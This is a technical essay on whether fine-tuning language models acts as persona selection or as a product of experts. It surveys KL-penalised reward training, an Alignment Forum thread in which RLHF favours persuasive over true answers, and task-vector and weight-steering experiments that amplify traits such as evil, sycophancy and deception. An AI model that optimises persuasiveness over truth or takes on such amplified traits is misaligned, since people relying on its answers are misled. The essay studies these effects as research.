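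Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) takes the place of the likelihood, and q* is the posterior. They argue that most of the method's usefulness comes from the penalty. Without it, the optimal model writes only the highest-scoring text, and they cite drops in fluency and diversity in tasks from translation to code generation. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for whole sequences of an agent's states and uses it to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents.

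This result does not by itself support the persona account. Both describe fine-tuning as a Bayesian update, but over different hypotheses. On the strict view, the hypotheses are authors, and each author's habits stay fixed. In the reading by Korbak and colleagues, each possible text is a hypothesis. If a developer discards every polite reply, for example, that is conditioning on the reply being rude, and the resulting model is rude 100 per cent of the time. Treating fine-tuning as conditioning therefore limits the model to the rudeness of its rudest author only if the conditioning selects among authors.

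Korbak and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning instead minimises a divergence from the distribution of the training answers. If 80 per cent of those answers are rude, a sufficiently flexible model will be rude about 80 per cent of the time on similar questions. A model that could only reweight the polite author and the blunt one could be rude at most 60 per cent of the time.

Actual training may not reach any of these targets. The posterior can lie outside the set of distributions a given network can represent. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account doesn't explain why, in practice, reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Hubinger and colleagues add that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. So the formula is best read as describing what ideal training would produce.

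### Persona selection as a restricted reweighting

Persona selection is a special case of the same formula. Fix one question, and let wₖ and wₖ′ again be persona k's weights before and after fine-tuning. The base model's p(y) averages the pₖ(y) with the old weights, and the fine-tuned model's q(y) averages them with the new ones. By Bayes' rule, if the base model has written y, the probability that it was writing as persona k is

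p(k | y) = wₖpₖ(y) / p(y)

Multiply and divide each term of q(y) by wₖ, then divide the whole by p(y), and the result is

q(y)/p(y) = p(1 | y) · w₁′/w₁ + p(2 | y) · w₂′/w₂ + …

The left side is the factor by which fine-tuning has multiplied the answer's probability. The right side averages the growth of each persona's weight, counting each persona in proportion to the probability that it wrote the answer. Setting r(y) to β times the logarithm of this factor turns selection into reward training with a KL penalty. This reward is unusual, however, because an answer is rewarded only for being evidence that it came from a persona whose weight has grown.

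The critic and the comedian are an example of how tight this restriction is. If they start with equal weights, the mocking joke is equally likely to have come from either. The formula then gives ½ · w₁′/½ + ½ · w₂′/½ = w₁′ + w₂′ = 1, so no amount of selection can make the joke more or less common, whereas the product makes it 1.8 times as common.

A rude reply from the base model, by contrast, has a 57 per cent chance of coming from the blunt author. If training moves all the weight to that author, the author's weight grows tenfold, but rude replies become only 5.7 times as common, rising from 10.5 to 60 per cent of replies. They would have to become 8.2 times as common to reach 86 per cent.

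As with any mixture, q(y) cannot exceed the largest of the pₖ(y). The formula also constrains answers far below that limit. If an insult about spelling and an insult about clothes are equally good evidence for every persona, selection must multiply their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative frequency cannot change. With twenty personas, nineteen numbers determine the factors for every possible answer. These are strong predictions, though an apparent violation might just mean that a persona is missing from the list.

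### A toy model with three submodules

In December 2022, a researcher posting as Buck published *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) A discussion in the comments centered on the gap between the ideal optimum and what a particular model can represent.

A commenter called davidad argued that RLHF does damage that filtering avoids, where filtering means drawing many answers from a model and keeping those that score well. Raters are impressed by answers that look well reasoned. In ordinary text, passages that look well reasoned also tend to be coherent and consistent with known facts, and a model trained to predict ordinary text preserves some of this correlation. According to davidad, filtering keeps the correlation, whereas reward training applies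 pressure to break it. Buck replied that with a KL penalty, the trained model gives each answer its original probability times an exponential factor for reward, and that this doesn't seem generally worse than picking the best of several samples.

LawrenceC agreed with Buck as long as the reward has no huge errors. For example, a million ordinary sentences might have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, while one adversarial sentence has a mistaken reward of 100,000. If all the sentences start out equally probable, a filter that accepts anything above 99 will return the adversarial sentence about once in ten thousand draws. The exponential formula will return it most of the time unless β is above roughly 7,200. At that β, the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4 per cent more probable than the worst, so the reward has almost no effect.

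Sam Marks then posted an example, worked out jointly with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, in which reward training does do worse than filtering. A model has three submodules. The first tries to be both true and persuasive, the second to be true without any effect on persuasiveness, and the third to be persuasive without any effect on truth. Their outputs, A, B and C, are random draws from three normal distributions with positive means. The model combines them using weights a, b and c, which cannot be negative and must sum to one:

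truth = aA + bB

persuasiveness = aA + cC

Developers want truth but can only measure persuasiveness. The first submodule contributes to both, so truth and persuasiveness are correlated whenever a is above zero, and filtering for persuasive outputs also raises average truth. Reward training, in this example, changes only the submodules' weights. It gives all the weight to whichever submodule adds the most persuasiveness per unit of weight. If C has a higher mean than A, this is the third submodule, and average truth falls to zero.

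For example, suppose the three weights start out equal, A and B average 1, C averages 2, and each has a standard deviation of 1. Before any training, the model averages 1 on persuasiveness and 0.67 on truth. Reward training raises persuasiveness to 2 and cuts truth to 0. If we instead filter the original model's outputs for a persuasiveness of exactly 2, they average 1.17 on truth. As Marks pointed out, filtering becomes impractical if the third submodule is much more persuasive. If C averaged 5, only about one output in ten billion would be as persuasive as the reward-trained model's average output.

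This looks like a counterexample to Buck's reply, and Marks said it had been confusing at first. Marks answered that the model cannot represent the distribution that reward training with a KL penalty would ideally reach. A commenter posting as paulfchristiano stressed the same point. The weights have to sum to one, so a model that turns up one submodule has to turn down another. Truth and persuasiveness compete because of this limit on the model's capabilities. paulfchristiano wrote that, with a KL penalty, such a limit is the only possible source of the mismatch.

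If training could reach the ideal optimum, it would leave the weights unchanged and raise the averages of A and C. With β set so that persuasiveness averages 2, truth would average 1.17, the same as with filtering. So the harm comes from the assumption that training can only reallocate weight among fixed submodules.

Marks doubted that the sum of the weights was the important constraint. Even with arbitrary weights, the model could only add up draws from three fixed distributions, and no such sum matches either the filtered distribution or the ideal one. Marks distinguished three limits: which distributions the architecture can approximate, which abilities are already latent in the base model, and how far several of those abilities can steer the output at once. Marks worried most about how the example modelled the third. Paulfchristiano had similar worries about how the example treated latent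 abilities and steering, since it leads directly to the conclusion that fine-tuning always trades truth against persuasion.

The submodules are not personas in the strict sense. The model adds their outputs together, whereas a mixture would pick one at random. But the example shares the strict view's central assumption, that fine-tuning changes the weights on a fixed set of components. Marks remarked that this view of a generative model as "a giant pile of capabilities" is in tension with the view of neural networks as flexible function approximators. Marks had little confidence in the example as an account of real training. Optimising too hard for a flawed reward also causes problems when developers merely pick the best of many samples, and the toy model doesn't reproduce that.

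### Why a product can fit anything

A serious objection to the product account is that no fine-tuned model could contradict it. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that any fine-tuned model is the optimum for some reward. Given a base model p and a fine-tuned model q, if r(y) is set to β log [q(y)/p(y)], the formula returns q exactly. This requires only that the base model give some probability to everything the fine-tuned model can write, which language models do. Because the formula fits whatever behavior training produces, the fit is not evidence for the product account.

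Describing fine-tuning as a product of personas doesn't help if the personas can be anything. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution P that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of distinct components. With two equally weighted components, for example, the first can be any distribution P₁, because pooling it with a second proportional to P²/P₁ gives back P. A model that gives only harmful advice could therefore be described as the product of a saintly persona and a second, presumably very strange, component that makes the combined advice harmful. Lee and colleagues say that words like "persona" are heuristic names for parts of their probability model.

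A product account makes predictions only once something in it is fixed in advance. Mixtures of promptable personas don't need this step, because their ceiling already rules out some behavior. A fine-tuned model that exceeds the ceiling is therefore evidence against the mixture, but it does little to confirm a product.

If developers reward rudeness and nothing else, two equally rude replies should keep their relative frequency, because the exponential factor depends only on the reward and is therefore the same for both. If insults about spelling become five times as common relative to equally rude insults about clothes, either the reward was not what the developers thought, or training didn't reach the optimum.

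Researchers could instead fix the experts by choosing a handful of personas that prompts elicit from the base model. They could then fit the powers on some questions and test whether the same powers predict the fine-tuned model's probabilities on others. The personas have to be few compared with the possible answers, because with enough personas, some choice of powers would again fit almost any fine-tuned model.

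Lee and colleagues obtain a result of this kind for a model made of several fixed personas, where only the personas' weights can change. One persona, "Luigi", is benevolent. If training raises Luigi's weight but leaves the model's overall distribution almost unchanged, then to offset this, either a persona with the opposite tendency must gain weight or other benevolent personas must lose it. They offer this as a formal version of the Waluigi effect, the observation that training a model towards a good trait can make the opposite trait easier to bring out. The theorem depends heavily on the premise that the overall distribution barely changes, but developers who fine-tune a model usually want it to change.

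The way a language model computes probabilities gives some reason to expect products. Just before it samples a token, the model computes a score for each candidate, called a logit, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Adding two sets of logits therefore multiplies the corresponding probabilities. Lee and colleagues note that any way of splitting the logits into a sum corresponds to a logarithmic pool. For example, if fine-tuning adds a term that favours rude tokens to the base model's logits, the result is a product. But this is true only of the last step, and changes to earlier layers can alter the logits in more complicated ways.

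### Multiplying probabilities while a model writes

Several groups have built products of language models on purpose. They wanted to steer large models with little compute and without training them, but their results also show what products can do in practice.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combined a base model with two fine-tuned ones, an "expert" trained on text with some desired property and an "anti-expert" trained on text with the opposite property. At each step, the combined model gives token t a probability proportional to

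p(t) · [p₊(t)/p₋(t)]^α

where p₊ is the expert, p₋ the anti-expert and α the strength of the steering. The anti-expert has a negative power, which the classical pools do not allow.

One experiment combined GPT-2 Large, the base model, with a positive expert trained on about 4,000 positive film reviews and a negative expert trained on about 4,000 negative ones. The test prompts were neutral, meaning that GPT-2 continued them positively about half the time. The positive expert alone wrote positive continuations 79.8 per cent of the time, the negative expert 24.3 per cent, and the combination, when steered toward positive text, 94.5 per cent. A mixture that picked one of the three models at random for each continuation, with fixed odds, could not have exceeded 79.8 per cent. Steering the combination toward negative text lowered its figure to 3.8 per cent, below all three models. The positively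 steered combination wrote more fluently than the positive expert but less fluently than GPT-2.

A product can be less extreme than one of its components. On prompts that GPT-2 never continued positively, the positive expert produced positive text 43.8 per cent of the time, but the combination did so only 36.4 per cent of the time. The product includes the base model's probabilities, which were very low for positive text on these prompts.

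Liu and colleagues also tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. They drew 25 continuations of each prompt and measured the share of prompts for which at least one was toxic. This share was 52 per cent for GPT-2, 46 per cent for an expert trained on non-toxic comments, and 13 per cent for the combination. A mixture can score higher on this measure than its components, but never lower than the lowest-scoring one, so no fixed mixture of these models would have reached 13 per cent. With only about 650 toxic comments to train the anti-expert, the method already worked about as well as the strongest rival.

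The experts in these experiments were fine-tuned, so the results show that a product can fall outside the convex hull of its components, but not that ordinary fine-tuning produces such a product.

Later work came closer to that question by taking the ratio of a small model's probabilities after fine-tuning to those before it, and multiplying a larger base model's probabilities by that ratio. This tests a restricted product account, because the multiplier comes from one model and has to work on another. Mitchell and colleagues call the method emulated fine-tuning and illustrate it with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small fine-tuned model answers with a place but can't identify the right city. The large base model can identify the city but also gives probability to his year of birth, which doesn't answer the question. Multiplying lowers the probability of the year,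 as fine-tuning did in the small model, and leaves the large model's probabilities to determine the city. Across three model families, this combination achieved nearly 70 per cent of the gain in factual accuracy that the large fine-tuned model had over the small fine-tuned one.

Like *DExperts*, emulated fine-tuning multiplies probabilities token by token, because rescaling over all possible answers would be intractable. This can give a different result from multiplying the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose two experts each begin with "Well" or "No" equally often, agree on what follows "No", and have no continuation of "Well" in common. A product over whole answers always begins with "No", whereas a product over tokens begins with "Well" half the time and only then reaches the point where the experts disagree.

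Liu, Han and colleagues used the same formula in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) and called it proxy-tuning. They steered the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with the 7-billion-parameter chat and base versions, and compared the result with the 70-billion-parameter chat model that Meta had trained directly. They tested open-ended instructions (AlpacaFarm), arithmetic word problems (GSM), toxic statements (ToxiGen) and misleading questions (TruthfulQA). All figures are percentages, and higher is better except for ToxiGen.

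| Test | 70B base | 7B chat | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM, correct | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, toxic | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

On average, proxy-tuning closed 88 per cent of the gap between the base model and the chat model. It beat both the large base model and the small chat model on every test except ToxiGen, where it tied with the small one at zero. These scores don't show that it lies outside the hull of those two models, because all the models always chose their most probable token, and under that rule even a mixture can outdo its components. It is more telling that a multiplier learned by one network transferred so well to another. The multiplier could also make very improbable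 tokens almost certain. When only the small model had been fine-tuned on solutions that put the final answer after four hash signs, more than 99.7 per cent of the proxy-tuned models' answers used that format.

Proxy-tuning requires models that share a token vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removed this requirement by working with bytes, and used a pair of one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to steer Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different family. Again, the combination consistently did better than both the large base model and the small tuned one.

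Transfer was much weaker for some skills. On the arithmetic problems in the table, the borrowed multiplier closed only 53 per cent of the gap. Liu and colleagues also used the multiplier from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write code to steer two larger base models on two programming tests. In three of the four comparisons, the combination did worse than the small code model alone. The larger models scored between 13 and 19 percentage points higher when trained directly on code than when steered.

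## Amplifying a trait by training and by scaling the weight change

Suppose a base model contains three personas with equal starting weights, which show some trait in 20, 50 and 80 per cent of their answers. A developer fine-tunes the model on answers that all show the trait. On the strict view, each example multiplies a persona's weight by the rate at which that persona shows the trait, so after n examples the weights are proportional to 0.2ⁿ, 0.5ⁿ and 0.8ⁿ. The model's overall rate rises from 50 per cent before training to 62 per cent after one example, 73 per cent after three and 79.7 per cent after ten. Further examples bring the rate closer to 80 per cent but never above it.

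Such a model can never fit its training data, in which every answer shows the trait. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss, which is the average of −log p over the training answers, where p is the probability the model gives each answer. If we count only whether an answer shows the trait, the loss is 0.22 when the model shows it 80 per cent of the time and 0.01 at 99 per cent, so raising the rate above 80 per cent still lowers the loss. Training can bring the rate close to 100 per cent only if it can change the personas themselves as well as their mix.

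Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, so it could alter how a persona behaves, though the effect might be very small in practice. Researchers can investigate this by amplifying the weight change that fine-tuning produced.

### Task vectors

Let θ_start be the full list of weights in the starting model and θ_tuned the list after fine-tuning. Their difference is the task vector, an idea that Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022:

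τ = θ_tuned − θ_start

Adding a multiple of it to the starting weights produces a whole family of models:

θ(α) = θ_start + ατ

The multiplier α is 0 for the starting model and 1 for the fine-tuned one. Values in between interpolate, values above 1 extrapolate, and negative values subtract the change. None of these models needs further training.

To see what scaling should do to behaviour, assume that each token's logit moves in a straight line as α grows. The logit of token t is then (1 − α) times its value in the starting model plus α times its value in the fine-tuned one. Since probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits,

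p(t) ∝ p_start(t)^(1−α) · p_tuned(t)^α

This is a product of experts, even for α between 0 and 1, where it is the logarithmic pool of the two models. If the two models behaved like the critic and the comedian from the earlier example, the model halfway between them would make the mocking joke more often than either does. Above α = 1, the starting model's exponent is negative, so the starting model acts like the anti-expert in *DExperts*.

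The arithmetic is simplest when a single token, such as yes or no, decides whether an answer shows the trait. Fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the trait by some factor, and scaling by α raises that factor to the power α. If the model shows the trait 10 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 40 per cent after, the odds have risen from 1/9 to 2/3, a factor of six. At α = 2 the factor is 36, which raises the original odds to four to one, a rate of 80 per cent. At α = 3 the rate is 96 per cent. Both rates exceed 40 per cent, the highest that any mixture of the starting model and the fine-tuned model could reach.

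It could still be a mixture of the starting model's personas if one of them shows the trait 90 per cent of the time. Selection also predicts some exaggeration beyond α = 1. Assume that fine-tuning changes only the mix of personas, and that doubling the task vector doubles the evidence, as if the model had seen every example twice. With the three personas above and three training examples, the model then shows the trait 73 per cent of the time at α = 1, 78 per cent at α = 2 and 79.9 per cent at α = 4. The product formula, applied to the same starting model and the same fine-tuned model, gives 88 per cent at α = 2 and 98 per cent at α = 4. The trait becomes more common as α grows under both accounts, so an experimenter who wants to distinguish them has to check whether its rate exceeds the rate produced by the best prompt.

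### Where the straight line fails

Logits are nonlinear in a network's weights because each layer works on the output of the one before. Suppose a toy network's output is a times b, with both numbers starting at 1, and fine-tuning raises each to 1.5 and the output to 2.25. Doubling the weight change (α = 2) raises both numbers to 2 and the output to 4, but a straight line through the first two outputs predicts 3.5. The error is small when the weight change is small, and it grows roughly with the square of α. Real networks also rescale their activations between layers and cut off some negative values, so their errors are harder to predict.

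Extrapolation can ruin a model even where log-odds change linearly with α, because scaling amplifies everything fine-tuning did, including changes unrelated to the trait. Many of these side effects are too small to notice at α = 1. Suppose fine-tuning raises the odds of a stray token against a sensible one from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The odds are then one in a hundred at α = 2 and even at α = 3. At α = 4, the stray token is a hundred times as likely as the sensible one.

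The formula also describes only the next token. An answer is hundreds of tokens long, and each token affects the ones after it, so the share of whole answers that show a trait can rise faster or slower than the odds for a single token suggest.

### Personality vectors

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, applied this method to the Big Five, the five traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. They fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on 10,000 dialogues that expressed a high or low level of one trait. They then made twenty scaled versions of each, with α from 0.1 to 2.0, or 200 models in total. They asked each model the 44 items of a standard personality questionnaire as interview questions and had GPT-4o rate the replies from 1 to 5. On a sample of 400 replies, its ratings correlated at 0.92 with human ratings.

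The correlations between the scores and α were above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, and traits continued to strengthen beyond α = 1. The scores at α = 1 and after subtraction were as follows.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, high trait | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Starting model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
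| Fine-tuned, low trait | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| High-trait vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low-trait vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

Most of the difference in agreeableness was already present at α = 1, where the two fine-tuned models scored 1.33 and 4.69. Extrapolation moved each score only about 0.2 further toward its end of the scale. The scale leaves little room for more, and the high-openness model had already reached the maximum. The replies changed more than the scores did. At α = 1, the low-agreeableness model said it was only interested in people who could help it reach its goals. At α = 2, it called the other person a pawn and promised to throw them away like trash.

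Subtraction worked badly. Subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the trait. Subtracting a low-trait vector should have raised it, but all five scores in Sun and colleagues' table fell below the starting model's, although their text says the trait rose. The replies after subtraction included disclaimers that an AI has no feelings. Sun and colleagues plausibly attribute the problem to overlap among the ten vectors, which all had cosine similarities above 0.3 with one another (cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles). The shared part presumably taught the model to chat like a person with a personality, so subtracting any of the vectors made it less like one.

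The overlap also caused trouble when they added five vectors at once, one for each trait. The correlation between settings and scores fell to 0.58, but recovered to 0.65 when they randomly dropped half of the numbers in each vector and enlarged the rest to compensate. A single vector did not noticeably harm instruction-following up to α = 2, but with five vectors it got worse once the multipliers added up to more than 2.

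The vectors also worked on a model already trained to play a character. A version of Llama trained to play Beethoven scored 2.4 for extraversion and, when asked, said it was shy. With the high-extraversion vector added at α = 1.4, it scored 3.9 and scoffed at the question, still speaking as Beethoven. This looks like a change to a persona, whereas the strict view allows only a choice among personas. The result may still fit the strict view if the vector selected a sociable version of Beethoven, which a model trained on a lot of text about him can presumably write.

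Sun and colleagues also compared their vectors with prompts. They report that the vectors gave finer and more expressive control than the alternatives, but the figures they cite for this are about another method, which adjusts individual neurons and moved agreeableness only between 3.0 and 4.2. The prompts listed five adjectives for each trait, with "very" or "a bit" in front to set the strength. When all five traits were set at once, these prompts had an average correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.65 for the best way of combining vectors, and longer trait descriptions written by ChatGPT reached 0.89. When the researchers instead counted trait-related words in the models' written self-descriptions, the adjective prompts and the best vectors were about equal, at 0.29 and 0.30. These correlations measure how reliably a trait follows its setting, so a method can score well without pushing the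 trait very far.

Prompting and fine-tuning had similar effects on the model's activations. Sun and colleagues gave the starting model a personality instruction, asked it and a fine-tuned model the same questions, and compared their activations layer by layer. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.90 in every layer. Without the instruction, the starting model's activations differed more from the fine-tuned model's in the deeper layers. The two models hardly differed on mathematics problems. Sun and colleagues conclude that the starting model already represents the Big Five and that the vectors mostly bring out those existing representations.

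However, two sets of activations can have high cosine similarity even when the trait is much stronger in one than in the other. Suppose they share a component of size 10 that is unrelated to the trait, and their trait components are 1 and 3. Their cosine similarity is then 0.98, although the second has three times as much of the trait.

Results from activation steering also suggest that the starting model already contains these traits. In *PERSONA* (2026), adding trait vectors to a model's activations gave a score of 9.60 on a personality benchmark, and supervised fine-tuning gave 9.61. So for ordinary personality traits, training seems to achieve little that steering along existing directions cannot.

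Two details of the set-up limit what these experiments can show about mixtures. Sun and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and at temperatures below 1 a mixture can show a trait more often than any persona in it. They also call Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "pre-trained", but it is already instruction-tuned, so disagreeable characters may be harder to elicit by prompting than in its base model. *PERSONA* reports that safety training hindered attempts to activate directly harmful traits, although some risky traits still appeared.

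### Vectors that can be reversed

Subtraction worked much better in *Persona Cartography* (2026), a study of six models from three families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. It used low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained without changing the original network. For each of the Big Five traits, one adapter amplified the trait and another suppressed it. Each adapter's effect on its trait mostly tracked the multiplier applied to its weights, and the effects of several adapters roughly added up.

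The training data probably explains the difference. Each training example paired an answer to imitate with an answer to avoid, and the same teacher model wrote both, so the adapter had little to learn from anything the two answers had in common. The resulting amplifiers and suppressors pointed in opposing directions, with negative cosine similarities, whereas all of Sun's vectors overlapped. Gemma 3 27B tends to express frustration when given an impossible puzzle. Its neuroticism suppressor reduced this frustration, and so did its neuroticism amplifier when multiplied by −1.

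The training procedure still had side effects. A control adapter, trained the same way but with instructions to leave all five traits unchanged, altered how often Llama apologised for mistakes it had not made. This effect was almost as large as the agreeableness amplifier's. Some of what looks like a trait at α = 1 and grows with α may therefore come from the training procedure.

With five adapters applied at once, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost little accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, until the multipliers added up to about 2. Beyond that, losses became likely. This is close to the point where Sun's combined vectors began to fail on the same starting model. The agreement may be a coincidence, because α is a multiple of the weight change from a particular training run, and doubling a light fine-tune can change a network less than a heavy fine-tune does at α = 1. Larger models seemed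 to tolerate scaling much better.

*Persona Cartography* also partly addresses the worry about instruction-tuned starting models. The adapters still worked when the model's weights were a blend of three-quarters base model and one-quarter instruction-tuned model. They worked less well on blends closer to the base model, possibly only because a base model doesn't reliably answer multiple-choice questionnaires.

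Fierro and Roger, in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, remove the shared component explicitly. They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, and take the difference between the two:

w = θ₊ − θ₋

Whatever both copies learned, such as a format or a typical length, largely cancels in the difference w. This method is called contrastive weight steering. If the logits were linear in the weights, adding αw to the starting model would reproduce the *DExperts* formula, with the two copies as expert and anti-expert, and a single network would compute the product of experts.

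In the persona experiments, the model answered simple questions under a system prompt that asked for either the trait or its opposite. The researchers then removed the system prompt and trained one copy of the model on each set of answers. This design is useful for studying mixtures because a copy that imitated its training answers perfectly would behave exactly like the prompted model, and so would lie inside the convex hull. Any behaviour outside the hull would have to come from imperfect imitation or from the subtraction and scaling.

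Fierro and Roger mainly compared their method, weight steering, with activation steering, which adds persona vectors to the model's activations. On questions unlike those used in training, weight steering often had the stronger effect before general capabilities started to suffer. In tests of sycophancy, activation steering affected the tone of the answers but changed their substance little, while weight steering changed both. When they steered towards evil, weight steering also generalized better to multiple-choice questions about ethical and unethical actions. When the model reasoned before answering, activation steering more often made the final answer contradict the reasoning. They did not search especially carefully for the best settings, so weight steering may be able to do more.

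### Extrapolating preference training

Researchers had already extrapolated whole assistants. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) took twelve open models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then further training on human or AI preferences. Their method, ExPO, uses the weight change from the second stage as the task vector. Their α starts at zero for the model produced by that stage, so the values they tried for these models, 0.1 to 0.5, are 1.1 to 1.5 in the notation used here.

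All twelve models improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Their scores, corrected for answer length, rose by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points. The 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 gained the most, going from 21.2 to 25.7 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues found larger gains in a controlled experiment that trained one 7-billion-parameter model on different shares of the same preference data. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones while keeping the model close to its starting point. The model scored 8.7 per cent before this training.

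| Share of preference data | After DPO (%) | After extrapolation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 20.2 |

A model trained on a fifth of the data and then extrapolated beat the model trained on all of it. Training longer or with larger steps on the same fifth raised the reward less than extrapolation did.

The formula for reward training with a KL penalty suggests why this works. DPO aims at the same optimum, in which an answer's probability is its original one times exp(r/β). Putting this optimum in place of p_tuned in the product formula gives

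p_start(y) · exp(αr(y)/β)

up to rescaling. Doubling the task vector would thus have the same effect as halving the penalty β, if the straight line held for whole answers. In the earlier example of the polite and blunt authors, scaling the change made at β = 1 by a factor of four would make the model ruder than the blunt author, just as training at β = 0.25 did. On this reading, ExPO undoes part of a penalty that was stricter than it needed to be. Zheng and colleagues make a similar argument, adding that the penalty keeps the weight change small, which is what makes a straight-line approximation reasonable.

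Reward rises with α only up to a peak, then declines. Extrapolation also exaggerates whatever else the answers preferred by raters have in common. In this dataset, those answers are longer, averaging 319 tokens against 277 for the rejected ones. For the model trained on 40 per cent of the data, even slight extrapolation made answers much longer without a lasting improvement in quality. The highest rewards generally came with answers of 500 to 600 tokens, well above the average for preferred answers.

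The starting point matters too. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated from the base version of Mistral 7B through its instruction-tuned version, the result got worse. Instruction tuning mostly teaches a text predictor to respond to requests, a behavior that can hardly be amplified. Sun's vectors also came from supervised fine-tuning, but they began with a model that was already an assistant, so a larger share of the change concerned personality.

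### Strong traits in coherent text

Extrapolation counts against selection only if the text stays coherent as the trait grows. A model that repeats one insult forever also lies outside every mixture of ordinary personas, but only because it is broken.

Work on activation steering has examined this trade-off more closely than work on scaled weights. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply when researchers strengthened a trait than when they pushed a model towards neutral behaviour. This held for all six personas and both models tested. A standard test of instruction-following did not detect the early stages of the breakdown. A model with scaled weights could likewise keep its score on a knowledge test such as MMLU while its prose deteriorated, so such scores are weak evidence that an amplified persona is intact.

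However, incoherence may result from a crude method. *Persona Dosing* (2026) compares steering methods by the strongest trait expression each can reach while keeping an average coherence score of at least 75. On a Qwen model, the usual method of adding a fixed vector to the activations reached only 3.3 for evil, while a more elaborate method, PersonaDose, reached 71.5. On a Gemma model, the figures were 21.2 and 68.9. Testing only the fixed vector could have led to the conclusion that these models contain no coherent evil persona. Adding a multiple of a task vector is just as simple a method, so if a scaled model becomes incoherent at α = 3, that is weak evidence about how far careful training could take the trait.

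### Stronger than the best prompt

The results past α = 1 show, at best, that an extrapolated model is stronger than the fine-tuned one. To be outside the hull, it would have to be stronger than the best prompt. Zheng and colleagues compared their models with the originals, and Fierro and Roger compared theirs with activation steering and ordinary fine-tuning. *Persona Cartography* compares an adapter with a system prompt, but only for persistence. Over fifteen turns of conversation, the effect of a prompt for low openness faded while that of the adapter did not, and the researchers had not matched the two for strength. Sun and colleagues compared their scaled models with prompts, but nobody had searched for the best ones.

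Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested the second claim for activation steering on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4.1 scoring each answer from 0 to 100. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and on misaligned behaviours such as deception and manipulation (71.3 against 69.4), and more than 60 points higher on hallucination. It scored far lower on imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), which Bas and Novak attribute to the factual knowledge that such imitation requires.

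Steering's narrow wins over prompting are not very convincing. The prompt was a single sentence that began "You are" and described the persona, so a better prompt might easily have made up a difference of two or three points. Across all the behaviours, steering also cut coherence from about 88 to 49 and nearly halved the answers' relevance to the question. Trait scores peaked at moderate steering strengths and fell at higher ones.

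Better prompts reverse the order. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, through instructions, descriptions and worked examples, with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and vectors added to the activations on four models. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to write text expressing a given emotion, and GPT-4o judged which emotion it expressed.

| Method | Intended emotion (%) | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
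|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 77.5 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Prompt with examples | 87.3 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Activation vector, strong | 92.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Only the strong activation vector beat the best prompt, and the text it produced was barely readable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat such cases as failures of the method and exclude anything with a fluency below 4. Under that rule, prompting with examples did best, and the other three models showed the same overall pattern. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues likewise found that in models that take on personas readily, a two-sentence system prompt instilled a persona at least as deeply as fine-tuning.

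The fine-tuning was not designed to make these models as extreme as possible, however. The training answers expressed an emotion in everyday sentences, and the score records whether GPT-4o recognised the emotion, not how intense it was. A model trained on furious answers could express much more anger than any prompted one without scoring higher. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also varied the strength of fine-tuning through the number of training steps, without extrapolating the weights. Their results weaken the assumption that training beats prompting by default, but they leave open whether scaling up the weight change from fine-tuning could do so.

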